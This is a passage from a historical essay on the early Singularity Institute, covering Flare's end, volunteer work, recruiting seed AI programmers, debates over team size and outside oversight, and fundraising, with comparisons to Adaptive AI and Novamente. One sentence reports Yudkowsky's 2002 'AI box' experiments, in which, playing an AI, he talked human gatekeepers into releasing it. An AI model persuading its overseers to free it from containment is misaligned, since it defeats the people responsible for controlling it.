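Accounts of Flare's end differ on the date and the reason. According to the 2005 article, the Institute quietly shelved Flare less than a year after the launch, when its "analysts" decided that inventing a new language for AI only showed ignorance of the theory. A later copy of the article, *Singularity Institute* (2011), says instead that the Institute gave more attention to Friendly AI. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the official cancellation to 2003. Work may well have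 stopped in 2002, with the announcement following later. The two reasons are also compatible, since both mean that the Institute decided theory mattered more than tools.

The "analysts" of 2002 were probably Yudkowsky and whoever he was talking to, since the same article lists Michael Wilson, who joined in June 2004, as only the second official researcher after Yudkowsky. Flare failed because its sponsor lost interest in the product. Neither account gives unreliable volunteers or a lack of money for better programmers as the reason. A paid team would have had to stop too, though it would probably have got further in the months it had.

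### The work volunteers did

After Flare, the Institute used volunteers mostly for publicity and administration. It appointed Christian Rovner as volunteer coordinator on 6 September 2002 and announced a mailing list for volunteers on 7 October. Between those dates it added new writing to its website. In *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, Yudkowsky (2002) listed two long introductions to the Singularity, a set of frequently asked questions, a page on why small donations matter and twelve short articles on subjects from nanotechnology to activism. He did not say who wrote them. Volunteers could have written much of this material, but he had been writing such pages himself for years.

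Rovner was probably unpaid, although the 2005 article calls him a "full-time" volunteer coordinator, which could mean a salaried job. If he had been a full-time employee from 2002, Emerson would have been the third such employee rather than the second, unless the article's count is wrong. In May 2004, Emerson also listed Rovner among the volunteers who deserved special thanks and praised him for making "tangible progress each week for eight weeks", which would be strange praise for someone who had been an employee for twenty months.

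If Rovner did work full-time without pay, he was the kind of person Yudkowsky had wanted to put on the payroll, unless Rovner had enough money of his own. His circumstances are unknown. Perhaps the Institute could not afford to pay him, or "full-time" was a friendly exaggeration.

The clearest example of volunteer work is a website about the film *I, Robot*, which was due out on 16 July 2004. The film took its name from a collection of Asimov's robot stories, and the Institute wanted to explain to people who had seen it why his three laws would not make an AI safe. In the May bulletin, Emerson asked for designers to build the site as a blog, writers, and promoters to get it ranked high in search results. The site opened on 14 July, eight weeks after his appeal and two days before the film. According to the 2005 article, people discussed the site widely, and Slashdot, a popular news site for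 programmers, linked to it.

The job suited volunteers. It had a fixed deadline and a result that everyone could see, and the work was easy to divide, since a person can design a page without having read the articles that will go on it. Mistakes also did little harm, because the Institute could take down a bad article.

Emerson credited the Institute's progress that spring to "considerable volunteer help" and thanked nine people by name. They met in a chat room every Sunday evening to plan the week's work. One of the nine, Michael Roy Ames, set up a Canadian branch in 2004 so that Canadian donors could claim tax relief, a task for which an organisation might otherwise pay a lawyer.

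Volunteering could also lead to a job, though slowly. Michael Anissimov had been an active volunteer for two years, and had already spoken for the Institute at a transhumanist conference at Yale, when it made him advocacy director in April 2004. The post was part-time, and a month later Emerson was still listing him among the volunteers. The Institute hired him full-time in August 2005, after he had moved to California. More than three years of his work gave it a much better basis for judging him than an interview would have, but this way of hiring works only for people who can afford to wait.

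### Looking for programmers

None of this produced an AI. On 30 April 2003 Yudkowsky posted an update to SL4. As the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* summarises it, he said the Institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on the theory and practice of rationality.

Recruiting through a book was slow, but it made some sense because Yudkowsky had always found helpers through his writing and wanted people with an unusual way of thinking rather than a standard qualification. A reader who finished a demanding book on reasoning and enjoyed it would have passed a sort of test. The book could attract candidates without the Institute offering salaries, although somebody had to support Yudkowsky while he wrote it.

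A year later, in the May 2004 bulletin, Emerson reported that the design of the AI was nearly complete but that the theory of Friendliness still needed a great deal of work. The Institute could not start building, but it felt ready to start forming the team. The team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky, and the Institute wanted Singularitarians with expertise in software engineering and cognitive science. Flare had been open to people who cared only about programming, but members of the core team also had to believe in the project.

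Emerson then wrote that "volunteers who make the grade" might be able to start immediately, part-time or full-time. Emerson did not promise successful applicants a salary. Even in 2004, when it had a safety policy and was looking for the best people it could find, the Institute was prepared to let unpaid people work on the seed AI. It excluded people based on ability and outlook.

He sent applicants to the requirements in "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer", a page on the SL4 wiki, which list members could edit. The page must therefore have existed by 18 May 2004. The 2005 article gives 1 June as the release date of "Becoming a Seed AI Programmer", a kind of job description that was presumably a version of the same text.

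Most readers of the bulletin could not have met this standard, but Emerson gave them other ways to help. They could suggest a suitable candidate, help with the *I, Robot* site or tell their friends about the Institute. He was also firm that every supporter should donate regularly, whether $10 or $1,000, so people who wanted to write the seed AI but were not good enough could end up paying for someone else to do it.

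Very few people seem to have passed. On 1 June 2004 the Institute announced Michael Wilson, a British software engineer, as an associate researcher, and he may have been the second confirmed member whom Emerson had not named. The bulletin also lists a Michael Wilson among recent donors, with a gift of $200. If this was the same man, he donated shortly before joining the research staff. At the end of 2005, Wikipedia's article on the Institute still named only Yudkowsky and Wilson as examples of its researchers, and said the AI would be programmed in the future, probably in C++ or Java. The private team that Yudkowsky had announced five years earlier had not yet begun programming it.

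### One architect or several

In September 2005, Wilson argued for keeping the team small on a mailing list called "seedaiwannabees". Justin Corwin disagreed and, in *Fwd: Introduction* (Corwin, 2005), moved the discussion to SL4 so that more people could join in.

Wilson doubted that a large team would help much. An engineer he respected had told him that really innovative software is nearly always the work of "a single mad genius". Wilson thought the first artificial general intelligence might be too, because such an AI is extremely hard to understand and explain, and does not divide into parts that people can work on separately. He had tried to design one with other people and found that this did not work for anything complicated, at least while the field was so young. The architect might have a team, but its members would follow instructions and design only the supporting systems.

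The point about dividing the work is the strongest. In a program with well-separated modules, a contributor needs to know only what the neighbouring modules accept and return. If the parts of an AI cannot be separated, everyone who works on one part has to understand the others, and the amount of explaining grows much faster than the team. A team of five has 10 pairs of people who must understand each other's work, and a team of fifty has 1,225. If Wilson was right, many of the modules Yudkowsky had hoped to get from volunteers could not exist in the form the Plan required, even if the contributors had been paid.

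Corwin replied that the idea of the lone genius was popular, especially in America, but had no evidence behind it. He could not think of anyone who had produced both an innovative theory and the complete design of something complicated. His main example was Google, whose founders had a simple idea as graduate students. Other people designed the cluster of machines Google ran on, the file system that held its data and the software that made it fast. Those systems then determined what the company could do, in ways the founders had not planned.

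He also thought that one person working alone is too likely to make conceptual mistakes. People develop blocks about their own theories, get interested in something else or run out of ideas. He believed that several people had to do important work on the core, though he accepted that an AI needs more central planning than most software and did not want anything as large as a corporate research centre.

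Neither Wilson nor Corwin had much evidence. Wilson relied on a colleague's remark and his own failed collaboration, and Corwin admitted that he was slanting his example. Google shows that a founder's idea can depend on other people's engineering, but company engineers designed its systems, so the example supports a larger expert team better than a project open to everyone. Wilson and Corwin were closer on that point than they sounded, since both expected a fairly small group. They disagreed about whether anyone except the architect should make the important decisions.

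### Who checks the design

Corwin's worry about mistakes matters more for Friendly AI than for a search engine, since one mistake in an AI's goals might be fatal. Whether extra people reduce this danger depends on what they do. The simplest argument for a small team is that each person who works on the goals could introduce a fatal mistake. Suppose the chance of this is 1% per person (an invented number) and nobody checks the work. Three people would then have about a 97% chance (0.99³) of producing a design without a fatal mistake, while a hundred people would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰).

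Suppose five reviewers check everything, and each has an even chance of noticing any given mistake. Only one mistake in 32 gets past all five, so the design by a hundred people is again about 97% likely to be sound. If the same reviewers check the work of the three, the figure rises to about 99.9%. On these assumptions, it is best to have few people writing and many checking.

But the reviewers help this much only if they tend to miss different mistakes. Five people who learned the subject from the same essays may all overlook the same thing, which is Corwin's point about theory blocks applied to a group. Outside reviewers therefore help more than their number suggests. Atkins, an outside reviewer, attacked the choice of XML in 2001, unpaid and within a day or so of seeing the notes. She could do this because the Institute had published them.

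Although the team was private, the Institute published a lot of its theory in those years. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky released in April 2002, gave outsiders a long account of how the AI might work. By May 2004, Emerson was describing the actual design as "much more comprehensive and sophisticated" than the one in that paper. *Levels* was still the most detailed public version late in 2005, so outsiders could only check an older design than the one the team hoped to build.

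Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted a different kind of outside check, government regulation. In May 2003, he argued on the SL4 mailing list, in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), that the Institute had made a fundamental error by neglecting the role of politics in creating safe AI. Yudkowsky replied that democracy has "known bugs" and that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows". He argued that people who felt entitled to decide because voters had chosen them would not have enough humility to survive the Singularity.

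Yudkowsky had a reasonable point about expertise, since legislators cannot determine whether a theory of AI goals is sound by voting on it. But if hardly anyone outside the team can judge its work, hardly anyone outside can judge whether the Institute picked the right team, which makes his own position harder to defend. Humility is a good quality in people who design dangerous machines, but it does not show that their design is correct.

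Despite some hostility in the exchange, the Institute asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did, according to his page *SIAI critique*. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that much of the disagreement stemmed from different views of how fast the Singularity would happen. If an AI takes years to get from human level to far beyond it, inspectors have time to find a problem and stop the project. If it takes a few days, the outcome depends almost entirely on the people who wrote the AI, so choosing them well matters much more.

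These arguments were about how many people should design the AI, how good they had to be and who should oversee them. Wilson's architect could be an unpaid amateur with a private income, and Hibbard would presumably have regulated volunteers and employees alike. In the messages found so far, no rejected volunteer complains about the selection, and no one on SL4 says that the core team should work for nothing.

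In practice, selection still depends on pay. When the Institute invited volunteers to join the core team full-time, it was choosing among people who were brilliant, shared its aims and could live without a salary. Few people are both brilliant and committed to those aims, and the lack of a salary probably excluded most of them, especially experienced engineers with families. This is a serious problem for an organisation that needs the very best person, because it loses candidates for a reason unrelated to their ability. Emerson did announce an appeal for money to pay a researcher in the May 2004 bulletin, but it was to pay Yudkowsky a "subsistence salary".

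## Raising money for one researcher's salary, 2001 to 2006

Yudkowsky is the only researcher the Institute clearly paid in these years. At first the money came mainly from his co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, and he received it as a research fellowship. According to *SIAI Fundraising*, a later analysis of the Institute's tax returns, he received grants from the Institute in 2002, 2003 and 2004. Their stated purpose was work of "unique relevance and value" to the Singularity or to AI, whether Friendly or not. That would cover almost anything he chose to do, whereas he had worried in the Plan that foundations would tie their money to particular projects.

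Yudkowsky (2002) told the Extropians list in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* that the fellowship paid $24,000 a year and that the Atkinses also let him live rent-free on property they owned. He guessed that he would need about $32,000 a year to live as before without their help, which puts the value of the housing at around $8,000. In the Plan he had allowed $50,000 a year for each of two developers, including all other expenses. The Institute was running its research with one person on about a third of the budget planned for two.

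This was an efficient way to pay for research while it lasted, because the donors sat on the board and already agreed with the aim, so nobody had to write grant proposals. But the Institute's only researcher depended on one couple for his income and his home.

### The appeal of November 2002

Brian Atkins announced in November 2002 that "a long series of personal financial issues" prevented him and Sabine from giving the Institute any more material support. They would stay on the board, and he stressed that they still thought the Institute well worth helping. He did not expect the loss to affect its plans or the donations in its main fund. He wrote that the only effect was that Yudkowsky's fellowship needed another source of money.

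Yudkowsky followed this with an appeal on 7 November. An earlier major donor had funded him through the end of February 2003, and he had some savings, so he was not in immediate trouble. If no new support came, he would keep working full-time until his savings ran dangerously low, then look for a job that left him enough mental energy to do some work on the Singularity. He said he would consider that a failure, because the work "cannot realistically be done on a part-time basis".

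This was stricter than Yudkowsky's view in the Plan, where a launch that failed to attract money could go back to part-time work. He did not explain the change. He may have made it because he was now working mostly on theory, and interruptions do more harm to someone holding a difficult argument in mind than to someone writing a web page. But when Emerson invited volunteers to join the AI team in 2004, he was willing to let them start part-time. Either the Institute had relaxed its standard or Yudkowsky had been speaking only of his own work.

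The main fund could not automatically make up the difference. Because Yudkowsky was both a research fellow and a director, the Institute funded his fellowship only with donations that donors had specifically released for that purpose. This was a sensible precaution against a director appearing to vote himself a salary, although the law did not require it. It also meant that general donations could accumulate while the only researcher spent his savings.

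Yudkowsky claimed substantial progress on two first steps, building a Singularity movement and working out as much Friendly AI theory as possible in advance. His main writings from the previous two years were *Creating Friendly AI* and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. In 2002 he had also run two "AI box" experiments, in which he played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Both gatekeepers let it out, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. This was a lot of work for $24,000 a year, but there was no program to look at, and a donor who did not already share his ideas would have found the work hard to judge.

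He thought foundations were somewhat likelier to help than before, because the Institute now had "a specific subproject" that needed money at once. He still considered most big foundations poor prospects because their fields of interest were too narrow, they took many months to decide, and their committees were full of people afraid of looking foolish to one another. He had more hope for small foundations controlled by one or two founders who could decide quickly, but he thought an individual donor would be best. He asked readers to approach anyone they knew who might really give, and not to write in saying how nice it would be if Bill Gates stepped in.

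### Whether a degree would help

Hal Finney, a programmer who had taken part in the list's 1998 debate on the Singularity, answered Yudkowsky the same day. He asked what the subproject was. He also advised Yudkowsky to list what he had achieved in the past year or two, compare it with his earlier goals, and set new goals for the next 12 to 24 months, because potential funders would want to see this.

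Finney then again advised Yudkowsky to go to school and get a degree, though he knew Yudkowsky had rejected this advice before. He said a degree would make Yudkowsky more credible and eventually make money easier to raise. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised nanotechnology and co-founded the Foresight Institute, had had to do the same. Finney thought credentials often count for more than the quality of ideas, and he was sorry about that.

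Yudkowsky (2002), in *The nature of academia*, replied that the subproject was the fellowship itself, which had a clear budget and could start immediately. This answer was slightly awkward because foundations like to fund projects, which end with something they can inspect, and a fellowship is mainly a salary. Finney's list of goals would have made the fellowship look more like a project.

Yudkowsky thought Drexler's career proved that a degree would not win over critics. Drexler had earned a doctorate and written *Nanosystems*, a technical book full of calculations, and as far as Yudkowsky could tell it had helped him "not one bit". People who had mocked nanotechnology without offering any numbers kept doing so. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, dismissed Drexler's machines on what Yudkowsky considered pure intuition, and Smalley's reputation carried more weight than Drexler's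 mathematics.

He concluded from this that scientists will accept a theory they dislike once experiments support it, but until then they go by status, even if one side has much the better argument. He thought the problem was worse in AI than in chemistry because AI researchers had so little evidence of any kind. The only decisive experiment would be to build a working AI. He expected that if he spent four or eight years on a doctorate, the sceptics would still ask for experimental proof, or tell him he was just one more person with a PhD.

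Drexler is a strange example of failure, though, because the Foresight Institute spent $404,000 in 1997, nearly seventeen times Yudkowsky's stipend. Nobody knows how much of that money Drexler's doctorate helped attract, but the Singularity Institute, which was struggling to raise $32,000, would have welcomed a budget that size even if it remained marginal.

Yudkowsky was also answering a different question from Finney's, which was about getting funded. Getting funded does not require winning over a whole scientific field. Foundation committee members who are afraid of looking foolish to one another can point to a doctorate to justify backing someone. A rich individual who has read the theory and likes it has less need of that protection. Finney's advice therefore made more sense if the Institute wanted foundation grants, and Yudkowsky's refusal made more sense if it expected to rely on private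 donors.

They also disagreed about how much time was left. Finney had never found a Singularity in 2008 credible. Yudkowsky asked whether he could have "those six years back" if, in 2008, the computing power for an AI suddenly looked likely to arrive by 2010 and a complete theory of Friendly AI was needed at once. A four-year degree would take up two thirds of the remaining time if only six years were left, but about an eighth if thirty were left, and in that case it might bring in money for the rest. Yudkowsky did not need to be sure of the date to worry about it, though no such emergency came in 2008.

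He conceded that a doctorate would be convenient, and said the Institute could recruit someone who already had one. Brett Paatsch, an Australian subscriber who described himself as an AI sceptic, made a similar suggestion to Yudkowsky. The first person to read a proposal is often someone who does not understand it and does not want to look silly for passing it to a superior. A partner with the right credentials gets the proposal past that person to somebody who can judge the idea.

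A partner with a doctorate would probably expect to be paid, unless he was an academic willing to lend his name for free. The Institute could not support one researcher, so it would struggle to hire another.

Paatsch also made the only concrete offer in the surviving replies. He was willing to forward some papers to someone he knew in Australia who funded young researchers and was interested in AI, though he warned that it would almost certainly come to nothing. He asked whether an intelligent, sceptical investor could be persuaded that Friendly AI was realistic by 2008, or even 2018. When Paatsch asked for something to read, Yudkowsky referred him to *Levels*, then a forthcoming chapter in a book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, and to some easier pages on the Institute's website.

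### Papers or code

Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience researcher in Stockholm, was more worried about isolation than about degrees. Yudkowsky had written that a reader of *Levels* either gets it or does not. Sandberg told him that this attitude drives people away, since a reader who has misunderstood a term has no reason to try again. Researchers judge a paper partly by how it fits with other work, including whom it cites and which terms it uses, so a paper unconnected to other work has to do much more to convince them.

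He feared that Yudkowsky would end up like Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur who had spent years on his own theory outside the universities. He worried that Yudkowsky might read in the newspaper one morning that someone else had come up with the same idea, developed it within the mainstream, and acquired funding and "lots of helpful smart postdocs".

Yudkowsky said this did not frighten him. He was concerned about failing to build an AI, or about somebody else building an unfriendly one first, and did not mind if historians forgot him. He thought he did not need to convince a majority of the field, or even a fixed minority, as long as enough people understood the theory to help build the seed AI. If a critic found a real mistake, he wanted to know, but he felt no duty to win over people who were not interested.

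He was considering writing one journal article on the evolutionary psychology of general intelligence for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. He expected it to take a couple of months and bring a few interested readers and a little prestige. He would write it if that seemed the best use of the time.

That was a reasonable test, but he left out the effect on fundraising. Two months is a sixth of a year, so an article that raised the chance of finding another full year's stipend by more than one in six would, on average, add more research time than it took to write. A single article probably couldn't do that, especially when the stopgap money would run out in February and a journal might take longer than that to reply. The case for writing one was much stronger for an Institute that hoped to raise money for ten years.

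In his rejoinder to Yudkowsky, Sandberg traced the quarrel to an older disagreement about how hard it is to make a seed AI. If a small, skilled group can write the seed and let it improve itself, the group can ignore nearly everybody else. Sandberg expected a messy problem that would need many groups. He thought papers were worth writing even if Yudkowsky was right, because convincing a small part of the scientific community would put a lot of brainpower on the problem and bring "potential for real funding". None of this required a university post. He had liked *Levels* because Yudkowsky had related it to other people's work.

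Rafal Smigrodzki, another subscriber, agreed with Yudkowsky that a doctorate would not help. He recommended something closer to a grant proposal, with detailed first steps, a list of small goals for the funding period and a rough timetable. If the AI was going to improve itself in stages, reaching the early ones would give both donors and Yudkowsky experimental evidence. This was a good answer to the claim that only a finished AI could prove anything.

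Smigrodzki also wanted Yudkowsky to work in public, with a blog, weekly summaries for people who could not program, and all his code posted online as he wrote it. Outsiders could then see each small success and try out the code. He thought "volunteer-driven development" would not produce the AI alone but could deal with many minor problems. He was thus proposing to use volunteers to help raise a salary, since a project is easier to fund when it has visible progress and people already working on it.

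Sandberg (2002) added that openness might reassure people alarmed by the thought of a small group building such a machine. Experience in genetics suggested to him that the public more readily accepts technology developed in the open. John Grigg, who had welcomed the Plan in January 2000, quoted Smigrodzki's advice to Yudkowsky in full and hoped it might be a turning point in his life.

Smigrodzki's advice would have reversed the Institute's decision to keep the design private. He argued that Yudkowsky could be open because there were no commercial secrets to protect, and did not discuss whether strangers might do something dangerous with the code. In 2002 this was a remote danger because there was little code to take. But the lack of code also made the advice hard to follow, since under its later safety policy the Institute would not begin programming until the theory was sufficiently complete.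 A theorist can publish weekly notes, but enthusiasts cannot download and play with them as Smigrodzki had in mind.

Yudkowsky was able to carry on. Some money continued to come in after the Atkinses stopped giving, including grants in 2003 and 2004, and he was still the Institute's research fellow in the spring of 2004.

### What the donors of 2004 could pay for

The Institute's May 2004 bulletin shows its income in unusual detail. In it, Emerson named nearly every donor from March and April and listed the amount each gave.

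| Donors | Gifts |
|---|---|
| Edwin Evans | $7,000 |
| Mikko Rauhala | $1,200 |
| Michael Wilson and an anonymous donor | $200 each |
| Jason Joachim | $150 a month |
| David Hansen | $100 a month |
| Jason Abu-Aitah, Aaron McBride and Ashley Thomas | $10 a month each |

The five monthly donors together gave $280 a month, or $3,360 a year, which would pay Yudkowsky for about seven weeks at the old fellowship rate of $24,000 a year. Evans's gift alone would cover three and a half months. If each monthly donor paid in both March and April, the Institute took in $9,160 over the two months, about 90% of it from Evans and Rauhala. This was an extreme case of a pattern Yudkowsky had described in the Plan, where he wrote that even charities which ask the public for small sums get most of their money from a few large donors.

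A charity can plan around monthly gifts, whereas the Institute could not rely on Evans to give another $7,000 the next spring. To cover $24,000 a year from monthly donors alone, it needed $2,000 a month, or about 36 people giving as much as these five did on average. If everyone gave $10, it would have needed 200 donors, which may well have been more people than the active core of SL4.

Small donors also mattered for legal reasons. To remain a public charity, an American nonprofit of this kind had to show that at least 10%, and preferably a third, of its support over four years came from the public. Each person's gifts counted as public support only up to 2% of the total, so a charity with a single donor would have only 2% public support.

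If the nine donors on Emerson's list were the Institute's only supporters and gave the same amounts every year for four years, with the monthly donors paying every month, the total would be $47,840. No one's gifts could count for more than about $957, so Evans's $28,000 would help the Institute's score less than two people each giving $200 a year. The overall score would be about 14%, enough to pass the lower limit but far from a third. The Institute therefore had a good reason to want the $10 donors, even though together they paid for less than a week of research a year.

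In the same bulletin, Emerson announced a plan to raise Yudkowsky's "subsistence salary". The Institute would first find major donors to pledge up to $10,000 in matching funds. It would then run a 90-day appeal, and the major donors would match every dollar that other people gave. Joachim, who already gave $150 a month, had pledged the first $2,000.

At best, the drive would raise $20,000, enough for ten months of the old stipend or seven and a half months at the $32,000 a year that Yudkowsky had thought more realistic. The Institute had to raise money twice, first to fund the match and then to use it, and would still not have a full year's pay for one person. If the major donors would have given the money anyway, a match also adds less than it seems to, and mainly gives other people a reason to donate before the 90 days are over.

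### The university as an employer

The argument about credentials came up again on SL4 in October 2004, in a thread called "SIAI: Donate Today and Tomorrow". Participants were discussing whether Yudkowsky could get academic support by publishing in journals or finding a research post. Robin Lee Powell thought that Yudkowsky's lack of a doctorate "pretty much rules out this avenue of approach".

Jeff Medina disagreed and suggested several ways for Yudkowsky to get around the problem. Many respected journals and conferences used blind review, in which referees do not know who wrote a paper and so cannot hold the author's qualifications against it. Medina claimed that even those without blind review never rejected good work merely because the author had no PhD.

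Blind review removes one obstacle, but not the one Sandberg had described. A referee who does not know the author's name can still see that a paper uses unfamiliar terms and cites little of the usual literature. Most people learn in graduate school how to write papers that referees recognise as part of their field, so a person without the degree may be at a disadvantage even when nobody knows he lacks it.

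Medina argued that a record of good work matters more than a degree for research posts. He cited Freeman Dyson, who had a distinguished career as a physicist without completing a doctorate. But Dyson made his name by solving a problem that leading physicists were already working on, while Yudkowsky first had to persuade AI researchers that Friendly AI was a problem at all.

Medina asked why Yudkowsky didn't get a doctorate if lacking one really was an obstacle. Doctoral students receive a stipend and support for their research, so Medina thought Yudkowsky might be better off as a student than at the Institute. Outside the United States, he could often skip the coursework and do only research. A few universities, including the University of Technology, Sydney, would award a doctorate for work the candidate had already published.

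A university stipend would pay for the research without relying on donors. It would support Yudkowsky for several years, perhaps at about the "subsistence" level the Institute was trying to reach, and he would have a degree at the end. Studying for a degree would also answer part of his 2002 objection, since the years would not be lost if he could spend them on his own theory.

That condition was hard to meet. A doctoral student needs a supervisor who accepts the topic, and the supervisor may want the student to work on something more conventional. Yudkowsky had disliked similar pressure from foundations. He also had no first degree, which most doctoral programmes require. A doctorate awarded for past publications would have spared him the years of study, but it required a body of published work, and most of his was on the Institute's own website.

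Medina answered Powell better than he answered Yudkowsky. Powell had said the academic route was closed, and Medina gave good reasons to think it was at least partly open. Yudkowsky had refused it because he thought it would take too long and the field would not listen anyway.

The disagreement was never properly tested. According to *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, the Institute still had no publications in established peer-reviewed journals after ten years. Yudkowsky had chosen not to spend much time on such papers, so their absence does not show that editors would have rejected him for lacking a degree. He contributed two chapters to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 scholarly book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, but Bostrom had joined the Institute's advisory board in 2004, so he already knew the work and could judge it without relying on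 a doctorate.

### Managers and a larger donor

By then the Institute had begun to hire people to handle its money and publicity. On 4 March 2004 it announced Tyler Emerson as executive director. Emerson was interested in nonprofit management, marketing and "relationship fundraising", which means building lasting relationships with donors. Michael Anissimov became advocacy director on 7 April, to represent the Institute at conferences, write for a wider audience and recruit supporters.

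Emerson was probably paid, since he was the Institute's second full-time employee, but no figure for his salary has been found. The Institute may have paid Anissimov little or nothing for his part-time work until it hired him full-time in August 2005.

A manager's salary was a large expense for an institute that could barely support one researcher. Even if Emerson earned only $24,000, Yudkowsky's old salary, the Institute had to find $48,000 a year for the two of them, and in March and April 2004 the donors other than Evans were giving at a rate of about $13,000 a year. But if Emerson brought in more than his own salary in new donations, the Institute would have more left for research than before, and Yudkowsky would no longer have to write the appeals himself.

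On 2 February 2005 the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. The obvious attraction was Silicon Valley, with its programmers and unusually large number of people who had become rich through technology. In the Plan, Yudkowsky had expected a few such donors to pay for most of the work. But the $24,000 salary he had considered enough to survive on in 2002, when he lived in Georgia, would buy much less in California.

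The Institute found its large donor within a year. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, led a matching drive from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. The drive matched other people's gifts up to a total of $100,000, ten times the limit of the 2004 matching drive. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes it as a success and as the start of many years of major support from Thiel.

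If other donors used the whole match, the Institute received $200,000 in two months, enough to pay Yudkowsky's original stipend for more than eight years. Nothing in the record shows how Thiel and the Institute met, and he might have become interested even without the move to California.

The match also suited the rules for public charities, because the Institute needed small donations partly so that it could accept large ones. A $100,000 gift from Thiel alone would have given the Institute a score of 2%. If other people had given another $100,000, each contributing less than $4,000, all of their money would have counted, along with $4,000 of Thiel's. The score would then have been 52%, well above the preferred third.

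*The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, a 2011 fundraising drive by the Singularity Institute, quoted Thiel's reasons for giving. He looked for places where a small amount of money could make a big difference, and he praised the Institute for doing "a phenomenal job… on a shoestring budget". In 2000, Yudkowsky had used the word "shoestring" for the kind of operation he wanted to avoid, because it wears people out. Low salaries look like good value to a donor who thinks like an investor, so an organisation that depends on such donors has a reason to keep pay low.

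## Companies and open-source code as other ways to staff the work

Peter Voss and Ben Goertzel each founded a company in 2001 to build a general AI and, like the Institute, recruited on SL4. They hoped to sell software along the way, which gave them sources of money that a charity did not have, but in the early years neither could offer newcomers much of a salary.

### Adaptive AI

Voss had listed a software company on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange, sold it and spent ten years studying intelligence, according to *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22*, an undated Emerj interview. On 10 December 2001, in *Adaptive Intelligence Inc*, Voss (2001) announced a new company to develop and sell a general intelligence engine. He was looking for staff, partners and investors. Programmers did not need AI experience, and he was open to part-time work and working from home. Within two hours Daniel Ust, a software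 testing specialist, offered to take a low-level programming job, mainly because he needed the practice.

A year later the company was called Adaptive AI and wanted one or two full-time people in Los Angeles to design and run training tasks for its system. Voss (2002), in *Seeking additional team members for AGI project*, warned that the pay was mostly "equity and satisfaction", with a small amount of cash. People who accept equity, a share in the company, are in effect investors who contribute labour instead of money. As an invented example, suppose a programmer gives up $50,000 a year for three years in return for 1% of a company that has a one in ten chance of succeeding. For the exchange to be fair, the company would have to be worth $150 million if it succeeded. The offer, much like the Institute's offer to volunteers in 2004, would mostly attract people who were unusually confident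 in the project and could live on very little cash.

There is no record of who invested in the company or how much they put in. Voss may have paid for much of it himself with money from the sale of his earlier business. The number of employees is also unknown. *This Friday*, a notice for a talk he gave in July 2004, mentions only "a team of developers since 2001". In *Job*, posted on SL4 in April 2005, Dienes (2005) advertised for a chief technical officer who would hire up to 20 or 30 engineers and scientists, but this hiring was only planned.

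The same advertisement promised that the company would build commercial products on top of the engine without designing the engine for any one of them. That promise was hard to keep. Voss launched the Smart Action Company in 2008 to commercialise the work, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss*, and he described its product to Emerj as a system for answering companies' telephone calls. He said that writing human knowledge into a program by hand is always a quicker and cheaper way to get good results, so there are "tremendous commercial pressures to make your AI narrow". A courier company, for example, wants the system to recognise parcel numbers by next month and does not care whether the system could learn to do so itself. Voss therefore used the telephone business to fund a separate research company, AGI Innovations.

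Yudkowsky warned in the Plan that investors would want products rather than a mind, and Voss's experience supports this. Yudkowsky also gave a new company a 90% chance of failure, but Voss ran Adaptive AI until 2017. A company can apparently last a long time if it sells something less ambitious than it set out to build.

Voss thought general AI could be dangerous, but he also wrote that it might provide tools to prevent disasters caused by biotechnology or nanotechnology (Voss, 2006). This is close to Yudkowsky's argument of 2000, though by 2006 Yudkowsky and the Institute were mainly concerned with the dangers of AI itself. No messages have turned up in which Voss argued about safety on SL4 or Yudkowsky replied to him. The surviving messages about Voss's company are advertisements and a job application.

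### Novamente and its contracts

Goertzel's previous company, Webmind, employed up to 45 people on an AI over three years and closed in April 2001 after its investors' money ran out. In February 2002, he told SL4 in *New Novamente team members sought* (Goertzel, 2002) that Webmind's successor had a team of eight, most of them in Brazil. The team had implemented about 20% of a new design, and he expected to finish building and testing it in three to five years.

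The eight divided their time between "Real AI" and data-mining products made from the same software because, Goertzel explained, they were dreamers who also needed to earn a living. New members would get shares instead of salaries, and would be first in line for paid jobs if funding came.

He said several people had tried to join as unpaid help during the previous year, and one had partly succeeded. The ideas were difficult and unfamiliar, and the team had worked together for so long that newcomers found it hard to follow. The work was also hard to do part-time, and few people could afford to do it full-time without pay. He thought five hours a week was probably too little to be useful, but 10 to 15 might be enough. He had noticed that most people overestimated how much free time they were willing to give. Applicants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, read for a couple of months and complete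 a small trial project before joining.

Goertzel still thought that another five to ten excellent people could cut the remaining time to one or two years. The estimate works if the eight were spending half their time on Real AI (he did not give the split) and the newcomers worked on it full-time. The eight would then equal four full-time workers, so three to five years would mean 12 to 20 person-years of work. With the newcomers, the team would equal nine to fourteen full-time workers and could finish in about one to two years. But this allows no time for the newcomers to learn the design, and it requires unpaid full-time workers, who he had said were rare.

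By September 2008 Novamente had more than 20 people, according to Conscious Robots' *Ben Goertzel* (2008). Its past and current clients included the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, the US Centers for Disease Control and a company that made content for virtual worlds. Paid contracts had brought in far more people than the appeal for volunteers had.

Novamente's application projects had done less for the AI. In *what would it take to move rapidly*, Goertzel (2010) estimated that he and his colleagues had built perhaps 40% of the design. Beyond the basic infrastructure, he said, they had largely built the parts that the application projects could use. He added that 40% of a brain does not give you 40% of what a brain does. His rough figures, which may not measure quite the same thing, put the project's progress at 20% to 40% over eight and a half years. He had once expected to finish in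 five at most.

A team that gives clients half its time might expect to take twice as long. There is a subtler problem if the clients also decide which parts get built, because the team may finish many parts and still be unable to test whether they work together as a mind.

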